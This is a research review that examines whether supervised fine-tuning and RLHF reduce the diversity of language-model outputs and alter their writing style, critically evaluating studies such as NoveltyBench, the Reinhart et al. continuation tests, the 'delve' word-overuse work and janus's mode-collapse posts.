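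RLHF did improve the responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model beat the SFT model at summarising Reddit posts and also news articles, which neither model had seen in training. In a separate instruction-following test, its advantage was largest on multi-step requests, which differed most from the training data. The evidence on news articles is weaker, however, because human raters found no such gap between the models. When Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against these raters, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summaries to the reference summaries 24 per cent of the time and the SFT summaries only 8 per cent, while the human raters preferred each to the reference 30 per cent of the time.

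All of these comparisons start from the SFT model, which had already learned to write one kind of text. They show how much diversity reinforcement learning removed, but not how much more varied the base model was.

### Comparisons with the base model

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions at two sizes. Three came from Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and were taken after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Instruct model. None of the four went through PPO against a learned reward, so the results concern post-training in general more than classic RLHF.

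When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came fairly close to giving each number equally often. The post-trained models deviated from an even spread by roughly ten times as much or more, and Meta's Instruct model answered 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

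The larger post-trained models looked better when asked for ten numbers at once. Three of the four came closer to an even spread than the base model did, but only because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. The base models most often produced three, while every post-trained model most often produced none. A score based only on how evenly a model uses its options can therefore make a less random model look more random.

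West and Potts also tested games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. The models played rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and countered their most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
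| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model is the hardest to exploit, but its choices are still far from random. In rock paper scissors, base models typically gave their favourite move a probability near one half, when the ideal is one third.

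West and Potts asked people to compare four-line poems by the base model, the full Tülu model and Meta's Instruct model. Raters judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it overall on only one topic. Across the poems, preference correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences would reward pleasant poems and do little to encourage original ones.

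The study is small, with five poems per model on each topic. Judging each model by its best poem also favours the one whose quality varies most. The base model's typical poem did badly, with a median preference rank between tenth and eleventh out of 15.

A model can also give varied answers without representing different points of view. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) designed a test for this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*. They created 150 simulated people by raising a model's temperature or by placing different personas or passages of text before the question. They asked each simulated person twice which colour goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". A real person's two answers tend to be closer to each other than to a stranger's. If a simulated person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different simulated people, the population is equivalent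 to one person answering at random.

None of the ten models matched human diversity on this task or on a second one about which animals or politicians resemble each other. Preference-trained models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that training. But only one of the five pairs, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, compares a base model with its RLHF version. In the other four, the counterpart was already instruction-tuned, and the preference training used feedback from AI systems instead of people.

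Comparisons with a base model also depend on how researchers prompt it, because a base model only continues text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, comparing time to things like a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87 per cent of the completions compared time to a river. They tested only five topics, and the effect was weaker on the other four, but it shows that a few words of context can change how diverse a base model looks, and therefore how large the loss of diversity appears.

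### Repetition in deployed models

Users of commercial chatbots mostly notice the repetition itself, whatever stage of training causes it. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 20 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. They counted two responses as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names counted as the same.

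By this count, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different responses out of ten, Gemini 2.0 Pro gave 2.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. So ten people asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same open-ended question would typically get about two different answers between them. The researchers also wrote eight responses to each of 100 prompts themselves. They all work or study at the same university, so they expected to understate human variety, but their answers were still more varied than those of most of the models.

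These scores depend on a classifier that labels two responses as different or not, and its labels matched human judgements on 79 per cent of test pairs. A more serious limitation is that all 20 models had been post-trained. Without a base model for comparison, the scores measure how repetitive the models are, but not how much of that repetition post-training caused.

Smaller models usually scored higher. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the count fell from 5.66 at 2 billion parameters to 3.03 at 27 billion. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the test, had the highest count, 6.74. Larger models may concentrate more on the answer they have learned is best, but developers may also train them differently, and the benchmark cannot separate these explanations.

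This repetition may have persisted partly because standard tests rarely penalise it. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues looked at 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90 per cent judged models on a single response to each prompt. Such a test does not lower a model's score for giving every user the same good joke.

Different companies' models also resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues (2025) called the combination of repetition within models and similarity between them the "Artificial Hivemind", and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes the similarity between models as the more critical of the two. A user tired of one chatbot's ideas may therefore not get different ones by switching to another.

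Fortier and colleagues tested open models from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 families on 100 of Jiang and colleagues' prompts, with 50 responses to each prompt. On most prompts, the average cosine similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.7, and the published samples read as paraphrases of one another. The prompts come from a set already known to produce similar answers, so the similarity would probably be lower for open-ended requests in general.

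Base models can resemble one another too. With the "Happy to help" opening, the base versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all compared doubt to a shadow more often than to anything else, and favoured a bridge as the metaphor for language. This is a small sample of metaphors, but it suggests that some of the similarity between chatbots comes from pretraining on similar text rather than from post-training.

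More recent models still produce less varied text than people do. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on writing mathematics problems and feedback on essays. Even with prompts that asked for variety, the models' outputs overlapped in wording 66 per cent more than material written by people, and were 27 per cent more alike in meaning. Those prompts cut the overlap in wording by about a third, which implies that with ordinary prompts the models' texts overlapped roughly two and a half times as much as human ones. This study also compares models with people, so it does not directly measure the effect of RLHF.

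Language models can be more varied than people as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this by dividing how often two of a model's responses to the same prompt match by how often two people's responses match. If people split evenly between two answers, two of them agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, two of its responses match 90.5 per cent of the time, so its ratio is 1.81. A ratio below 1 means the model is more varied than people are.

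On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four small instruction-tuned models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the measure was similarity between solutions instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Some models were therefore more varied than human programmers, even after instruction tuning. Whether a model counts as too narrow depends on the task and on the people it is compared with.

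### Counting only usable responses

Random text scores very well on most measures of diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that only diversity among good responses is valuable, and that measuring it this way reverses the usual conclusion that preference training reduces diversity.

They tested the idea on programs, because a computer can check both quality and meaning. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify a program's input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they give the same outputs on all the tests, even if their code looks different.

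Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 6 work, and each of the 6 does something different. After preference training, 24 of the 32 work, but they do only 12 different things. The trained model repeats itself far more, since half its working programs are duplicates, but it still gives a user twice as many different working programs.

Real models showed a similar pattern. Shypula and colleagues compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. All three kinds of post-training raised effective semantic diversity, which counts variety in meaning only among outputs of adequate quality. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the base models and about 2.5 higher than the SFT models. DPO's advantage over SFT was small and not statistically significant. On measures that don't account for quality,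 reinforcement learning and DPO both reduced variety in program structure and wording.

Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Preference training therefore narrowed the range of working programs, and these models scored higher on overall diversity only because many more of their programs worked. The published breakdown of valid programs compares preference training only with SFT, so it doesn't show whether the base models' few working programs were even more varied.

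The paper's pairwise diversity score also favours models that write more working code, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. If all of a model's working programs are identical, about 18 per cent of pairs count as different when 10 per cent of its programs work, and about 50 per cent when half of them work. The score nearly triples, although the user still gets only one distinct working program.

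Shypula and colleagues tested creative writing with 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini judge the quality of the stories and how much pairs of them overlapped. In the judge's raw scores, reinforcement learning reduced diversity by more than five standard deviations relative to the base models. In the quality-weighted scores, it increased diversity by almost four.

Such a large reversal is possible because the weighted score multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of both. Suppose two base-model stories each have a quality of 0.4 and differ by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.14. Two polished stories with a quality of 0.9 that differ by only 0.4 score 0.32. Doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score, so the result depends heavily on whether the judge rates quality soundly. If the judge gives higher ratings to the fluent,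 pleasant style that post-training produces, stories in that style will count for more in the measure of useful variety.

By contrast, Sorensen and colleagues (2025) found that on tasks with many checkable answers, post-trained models covered fewer of the valid ones. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of what different studies mean by diversity, includes their work.

The two results are compatible if the base models differed in how often they succeeded. Suppose preference training raises the share of usable responses from 20 to 80 per cent. Usable responses are then four times as common, so the trained model produces more usable variety overall unless its usable responses are less than a quarter as varied as the base model's. If the base model already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect success rate after training can make up for only a 10 per cent loss of variety.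 West and Potts discarded only a small fraction of the random numbers that their models gave, so post-training could do little to offset the loss of variety by improving validity.

The quality argument is therefore strongest for weak base models on difficult tasks. It weakens when researchers give a base model a good prompt or discard its failures. Someone who can sample a base model many times and keep only the good results might get more variety than from a chat model, but most users want the first response to be usable.

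NoveltyBench combines quality and variety by estimating how much a user gains from reading responses one after another. It assumes an 80 per cent chance that the user wants another response after each one, and gives no credit for repeats. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10, while one that gives ten different middling answers scores 5. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct responses but scored only 2.81 because many were poor. GPT-4o scored 3.27 with fewer than half as many distinct responses. The small Gemma 2 model scored highest, at 4.63, so adjusting for quality doesn't always favour the largest or most heavily trained models.

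### When a single answer is enough

Another defence of narrowing is that one longer answer can cover what is spread across many base-model samples (Lake et al., 2024). Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. Five samples from a base model might each give one suggestion, such as avoiding coffee, keeping regular hours or darkening the room. A chat model might list all five every time. Its per-prompt diversity would be close to zero, but each user would learn more from one of its responses than from one of the base model's.

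After RLHF, a model may combine in one response several answers that the base model would have given in separate responses. This registers as a severe loss of diversity on measures that compare whole responses. RLHF often makes responses longer, so some of the decline in published scores may reflect this merging. That explanation works best for information and advice, where a response can add another item. It works badly for stories, because nobody can combine five plots into one story without losing most of what made them different. It also fails when the user asks for only one thing, such as a name for a cat.

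*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that some narrowing may be desirable, since RLHF is partly meant to remove a base model's false, hostile and irrelevant continuations. Karouzos and colleagues draw a related distinction for Olmo 3 between losing varied errors and genuine narrowing.

How much variety is ideal depends on the request:

| Request | Ideal pattern over many responses | Typical sign of failure |
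| --- | --- | --- |
| "What is the capital of Kenya?" | The same correct answer every time | Any variety in the answer |
| "Name a capital city in Africa" | Many different correct answers | The same city every time |
| "Pick a random number from 0 to 10" | Each number equally often | A strong preference for 7 |
| "Answer this survey as an American voter" | The same proportions as real voters | Nearly always the majority's answer |
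| "Write a story about a lighthouse" | Many good stories with different ideas | One plot with different names |

A higher diversity score is a change for the worse in the first row and for the better in the second, even though both requests are factual. Averaging over such prompts can therefore hide two changes that users would judge differently. For example, RLHF might remove wrong answers to factual questions, which is an improvement, while also removing unusual plots from stories.

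Narrowing can be harmful even when there is only one right answer. If a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time, narrowing can make it give that answer every time. This makes the model reliable if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, a user who asks again to check will see the same mistake and no sign of doubt. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that information about uncertainty can be lost. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was noticeably worse after post-training.

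Loss of diversity needs a different standard for stories, because there is no correct story to converge on. A reader who sees a single story may find nothing wrong with it. The loss appears only when the reader asks for another story, or when many people use the same model.

### Effects on people's writing

A writer who asks a chatbot for a plot usually sees one suggestion and cannot tell whether other writers received the same one. If the model suggests one particular plot 60 per cent of the time, about 600 of every 1,000 writers who accept the first suggestion will start from the same idea. Each of them may still write a better story than they would have alone.

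Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied short stories written with and without help from generative AI. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, the help could raise readers' ratings of individual stories, but it also made the stories more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in brainstorming. People who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people who used a different creativity tool, but their ideas differed less from person to person.

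Neither result isolates the effect of RLHF, since any shared source of suggestions could make people's work more alike. The most relevant evidence comes from Padmakumar and He (2023), who compared essays people wrote with help from a base model with essays written with help from InstructGPT, which was tuned with RLHF. Shypula and colleagues report that the InstructGPT essays were less diverse in meaning. Both groups had help from a language model, which suggests that the difference came from the training that turned the base model into InstructGPT.

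Because InstructGPT also went through SFT, we can't tell from the comparison which stage caused the loss. The comparison does show that diversity can fall even when human writers are free to reject or rewrite the model's suggestions. Writers who edit heavily or have strong ideas of their own should be less affected than those who accept the first suggestion.

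## Whether the base model's writing style survives

Diversity scores don't measure style, so we need separate evidence on whether a tuned model still writes like its base model. A base model continues a legal judgment in legal prose and a teenager's blog in slang, so it has no single style to preserve. Word-by-word comparisons suggest that tuning changes few of the base model's word choices, but comparisons of whole passages show that tuned models are much worse than base models at matching the style of the text they continue.

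### Comparing next-token rankings

The best-known evidence that the base model's style survives comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the tuned model's response so far, then checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token.

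When Llama 2 7B was compared with its chat version, the base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and second or third at another 14.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8 per cent, where the token ranked fourth or lower, shifted positions. In one response, the answer "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed's size were at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic ones, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the "1" that starts a list, and words used in refusals and safety warnings.

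Two other pairs of models, Vicuna with Llama 2 and Mistral Instruct with Mistral, gave similar results. Lin and colleagues put the share of shifted tokens at 5 to 7 per cent across the three pairs. Vicuna and Mistral Instruct had been through only SFT, so a change of this size evidently doesn't require RLHF.

Even this small share of tokens can account for a large change in style. In a response of 200 tokens, 5 to 7 per cent is 10 to 14 tokens, enough for a polite opening, a numbered list, a "However" and a closing reminder. The method also gives the base model the tuned model's words as context. Once a response has begun "Here are some ideas: 1.", almost any language model will continue the list, so most of the list counts as agreement, even though the base model might have told an anecdote if it had written the response from the start. A few early words can greatly change what follows.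 In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, a short cheerful opening made most of a base model's metaphors about time the same.

Lin and colleagues find that the base and tuned models' predictions grow closer as a response gets longer, and they take this as a sign that tuning is superficial. But the predictions would also converge if the opening of the response had already set the style and the base model were continuing in it.

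Rankings also don't show changes in confidence. Suppose the base model gives its top token a 40 per cent chance at each of 20 positions, and the tuned model gives the same token 95 per cent. All 20 positions count as unshifted, yet the chance of producing exactly those 20 tokens rises from about one in 90 million to more than one in three. Later work suggests that such narrowing is common. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the OLMo 2 models' branching factor in story writing, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step, fell during both SFT and DPO.

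Lin and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the base model can write in the assistant's style once someone has started it off, but it doesn't show that the assistant still writes like the base model.

### Comparing whole passages

Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts and compared the next 500 words from each model with the human author's. The texts ranged from academic articles and news to fiction, podcasts, blogs and film scripts. The two Llama 3 base models received only the text. The two Llama 3 Instruct models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini also received an instruction to continue in the same style, tone and diction.

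The comparison used 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed to distinguish kinds of writing, most of them counted per 1,000 words. The tuned models used present participial clauses, which are built around an "-ing" verb, at two to five times the human rate. For example, GPT-4o wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The tuned models also used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "consumption", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who did the action about half as often as people. On all three features, the Llama 3 base models were closer to the human rates.

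Vocabulary changed much more than grammar. Both GPT-4o models used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as the human authors, and some obscenities less than a hundredth as often. No base version of GPT-4o is public, so these figures compare the models only with human authors. But in the Llama 3 models, tuning likewise made some words far more common and others far rarer than in the base versions.

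Using only the 66 features, a classifier identified whether the human author or one of the six models had written a passage 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. When it was wrong, it had usually confused two sizes of the same model, such as the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models. So tuning changed Llama 3's grammar more recognisably than a ninefold difference in size did. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

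Some features of the base model's style survived tuning. All four Llama 3 models, base and tuned, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people do and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". The GPT-4o models joined clauses this way less often than people do and used more softening words. Tuning therefore seems to have added a shared assistant style on top of features that Llama 3 already had.

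Part of the gap may come from the chat format, which made the tasks slightly different: a base model extends a document, while a chat model responds to a request about one. But the tuned models were explicitly told to match the style and had about 500 words of it to copy, so their failure is a problem of steerability as well as default style.

More recent work finds a similar noun-heavy style when people use chatbots to write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had 50 per cent fewer pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Models asked for only minimal edits to existing essays still cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, whereas human editors typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that newer, instruction-tuned models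 write news with a narrower range of grammar and vocabulary than older models without such tuning. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning, because the first lacks a base model and the second compares different generations of models.

### Why chatbots overuse words such as "delve"

Overused words offer a more specific test, because researchers can check whether raters favour them. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found 21 words whose use had jumped since 2020 without an obvious cause and which ChatGPT used more than human authors did. "Delves", for example, had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words by 2024.

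They then looked for the source of these words. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and scientific text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which makes pretraining data an unlikely explanation. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but they found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English. A comparison of two Llama 2 models suggested that tuning was the source. The base model predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites about equally well, while the chat model predicted the rewrites clearly better than the human abstracts. However, any feature of ChatGPT's prose could have caused that difference, and Llama 2 Chat had gone through SFT as well as RLHF.

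A rating experiment with 201 people in India was inconclusive. Participants showed no significant overall preference between abstracts with and without the 21 words, but tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the opening sentence. By then the word may have been notorious as a sign of AI writing.

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete 9,853 abstracts, and compared how often each version used each word. "Underscore" as a verb rose from 4.3 occurrences per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the Instruct model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, although the base figure represents only one or two occurrences. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did. The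 list included oddities such as "radar", which came from a few abstracts on that subject.

Next, they tested whether raters like the words that tuning had promoted. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters, and kept about 4,000 judgements after excluding careless participants. Raters chose the version with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time.

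Even a preference this slight could visibly change a model's vocabulary. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the ratio of word-heavy to word-light abstracts by about 7. That alone would not explain the 29-fold rise in the use of "underscore", which would require a β of about 0.03, a stronger preference, or some contribution from SFT.

The statistical evidence for the preference is weaker than it looks. A simple test gave p < 0.01, but it treated up to 20 judgements from each participant as independent. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and reported an even stronger result. However, that test compared the preference with zero instead of with 50 per cent, which would be an even split. The model's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (p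 ≈ 0.13).

The details also complicate the explanation. Raters chose the word-heavy version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5 per cent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward also removed every version containing "delve" or the other best-known AI words, because "delve" was already notorious. Their experiment therefore tests whether raters like this kind of vocabulary, but can't show whether they ever liked "delve" itself.

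### Increases of 200,000 per cent

Some published figures suggest much larger changes. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) measured how often 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and "in conclusion", appeared in the output of 17 models, including 13 existing ones. Mahapatra then divided each feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a sample of training text. On average across the 13 existing models, headers appeared at 16,853 per cent of their rate in the sample and semicolons at 3.2 per cent.

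The highest figure, for headers in a small OLMo Instruct model, is 209,675 per cent, or about 2,100 times the baseline. Headers made up only 0.000042 per cent of tokens in the baseline sample, which came from OLMo's training collection, Dolma. If that sample was about 30 million tokens, as the one from another collection called the Pile was, it contained about 13 headers. Multiplying the figures gives the model's actual rate, which we can then compare with the other collection:

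| Feature and model | Reported multiple of baseline | Implied rate per 1,000 tokens | Multiple with the other collection as baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headers, OLMo 1B Instruct | 2,097 (Dolma) | 0.9 | 2.6 (Pile) |
| "In conclusion", OLMo 1B Instruct | 248 (Dolma) | 1.1 | 81 (Pile) |
| "Delve into", Llama 3.1 8B base | 178 (Pile) | 0.1 | 25 (Dolma) |

The OLMo model wrote about one header per 1,000 tokens, which is noticeable but hardly a collapse of language. That is 2,097 times or 2.6 times the normal rate, depending on which collection is used as the baseline. The mean header rate across all 13 models is 169 times the baseline, but it falls to about 8 times when OLMo is excluded.

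Claude 3.5 Haiku's reported rate of bullet points is 139 times that of the Pile, which Mahapatra used as the baseline for commercial models. That would mean a bullet marker every six or seven tokens, so either the baseline or the detector is probably wrong.

Genre accounts for some of the rest. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, such as a detailed analysis of remote work, while the baseline covered every kind of document. People answering the same prompts would also write "in conclusion" more often than people in general. Mahapatra calls this context shift and considers it the main cause, adding that a header or list makes further headers and lists more likely. This dependence on earlier tokens also limits what next-token rankings can show. Reinhart and colleagues largely avoided the genre problem by comparing continuations of the same text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in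 LLM-generated texts* (2025) deals with unstable baselines by dividing a model's stylistic shift by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human writing.

Mahapatra's most striking claim is that instruction tuning and RLHF don't cause the AI style, because base and tuned models diverge from their baselines by statistically indistinguishable amounts. The evidence is four pairs of models, with each score averaging the 24 multiples:

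| Pair | Base model | Instruct model | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of these pairs compares an SFT model with the same model after RLHF, so they can't show whether RLHF has any effect beyond that of SFT. The Mistral pair also isn't fully matched, since the base and Instruct models come from different releases.

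A p-value of 0.26 means that a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if tuning had no effect. It doesn't make "no effect" the likely explanation, particularly when a 13-fold increase in the average isn't significant. Averages of raw multiples are very sensitive to a single extreme feature. If tuning doubled the frequency of 23 features and made a 24th a thousand times more common, every feature would have increased, but a paired t-test on the multiples would give p ≈ 0.32, because the outlier inflates the variance along with the mean. The same test on the logarithms of the multiples would give p ≈ 0.001.

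The averages also change little when features become rarer, so a tuned model could lose half its punctuation and keep almost the same score. A feature that started at the baseline rate lowers a model's score by at most 0.04 if it disappears, while one that becomes 30 times as common raises it by 1.2.

The individual probes support a weaker version of the claim, that some of the AI style is present before tuning. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, has the highest rate of "delve into" in the study. Recent pretraining data may contain a lot of text from earlier chatbots, in which case a new base model would learn their habits before any rater saw its responses.

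### What preference training can be blamed for

Most of these comparisons set a base model against a finished chat model, which has had both SFT and preference training, yet writers often attribute the differences to RLHF. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X but Y" construction that chatbots overuse, says RLHF is probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference and that it measured no base model.

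*Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often 12 open base, SFT and DPO checkpoints, with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, used the Mandarin version of the construction. The rates ranged from 0 to 1.41 occurrences per 10,000 characters, and ten of the twelve were below 0.5. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Published SFT and DPO recipes therefore don't necessarily cause overuse. Commercial training may cause it, for example through different preference data or a different reward, but companies don't release the checkpoints that would show which stage is responsible.

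Preference training can change a model's style, from the length of its responses to its use of a single word. The evidence is strongest where researchers can isolate the effect of this training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared OLMo 3 immediately before and after DPO and found that the later checkpoint wrote substantially longer responses. OpenAI's account of the goblin metaphors goes further, because the company identified the reward that favoured them.

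Preference training plausibly contributes to the increased use of words such as "underscore", but the evidence from raters is too weak to show by how much. The grammatical changes are smaller and better measured. We can attribute them to tuning as a whole, but can't yet say how much each stage contributes. Repeating Reinhart and colleagues' continuation test on an open model's base, SFT and DPO checkpoints would show when the extra "-ing" clauses and abstract nouns appear.

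## Which training stage causes the narrowing

Many people came to associate RLHF with mode collapse because of text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions without using RLHF. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus compared it with davinci, a base version of GPT-3. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, and often gave its next word a probability above 99 per cent, while davinci's replies varied widely. When janus rewrote the middle of a text-davinci-002 reply, the model usually returned to the same ending, once word for word.

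In a cleaner comparison, janus asked davinci and text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100 and had them complete the line "Ok, the integer is". Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. The effect depended on the prompt. When janus wrote the request as a Python session, text-davinci-002 gave a more even spread than davinci, but its spread was much less even when the same code appeared inside a chat.

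janus picked out these striking examples and did not report averages over a fixed set of prompts. Readers later pointed out that text-davinci-002 descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of the differences from davinci may predate any tuning.

### The correction and the reply

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had RLHF in its title. After several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, janus added a correction and publicised it in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Commenters there shared OpenAI's description of the method, FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The post's observations therefore show that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning.

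Human preferences could still be a cause of the narrowing, because text-davinci-002 was trained on top-rated outputs, which is itself a way of optimising for ratings. One commenter reported that OpenAI's Jan Leike told them these outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies from the outputs.

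By 2023 OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it did train with PPO. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) repeated some of the tests on this model, using two of janus's requests for a random number, a reworded request, a prompt that imitated a Python session and one that imitated a command line. The paper measured the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities. The RLHF model did not collapse on 97, and its entropy was not consistently lower than the base model's.

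The reply also revisited a story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA. When text-davinci-002 continued the story, it kept cutting it short by having the narrator leave. The narrator also left in six of ten continuations by davinci, so this ending was not unique to the tuned model. But the sampling temperature was 0.3, which narrows any model's output, and three of the other four continuations repeated endlessly.

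This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to diversity. It comes from a handful of prompts, OpenAI's interface did not show the probabilities of every token, and the entropy of a single number is a poor guide to how varied stories or poems will be. One commenter who had written a lot of poetry with these models ranked davinci as the most varied and text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, as the least. The same commenter noted that a model can be uncertain about every word and still end every story the same way, such as at a wedding.

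### Uncertain words and repeated ideas

Token-level diversity, meaning uncertainty about each next word, can stay high while whole outputs become more alike. In the earlier example of 100 story themes, a policy that always picks the same theme loses only about one per cent of its uncertainty per token, even though every user gets a story with that theme.

O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of diversity after each step of a controlled training pipeline and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training affect the two kinds differently. Some later papers cite this work as evidence that the reward step causes collapse, while others cite it as evidence that SFT does. A claim that one stage causes the collapse is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of diversity, and the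 2023 reply measured only the token-level kind.

### How supervised training narrows a model

SFT raises the probability of the example responses, and the standard loss has no term to preserve the base model's other responses. Suppose a base model uses 100 story themes equally often, but the examples contain only five. A model that fits the examples perfectly uses those five and drops the other 95. If RLHF then uses this narrower model as its reference, the KL penalty discourages the model from recovering them.

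How much diversity SFT removes should therefore depend on who wrote the examples. Responses from many human authors can preserve considerable variety, but developers now often use responses from other language models, and SFT then copies those models' narrowness too. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from more diverse sources preserved more of the breadth of a model's output.

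*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) found that models lost diversity during SFT on reasoning tasks. As their accuracy on a single attempt improved, their chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that supervised data causes the narrowing. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt.

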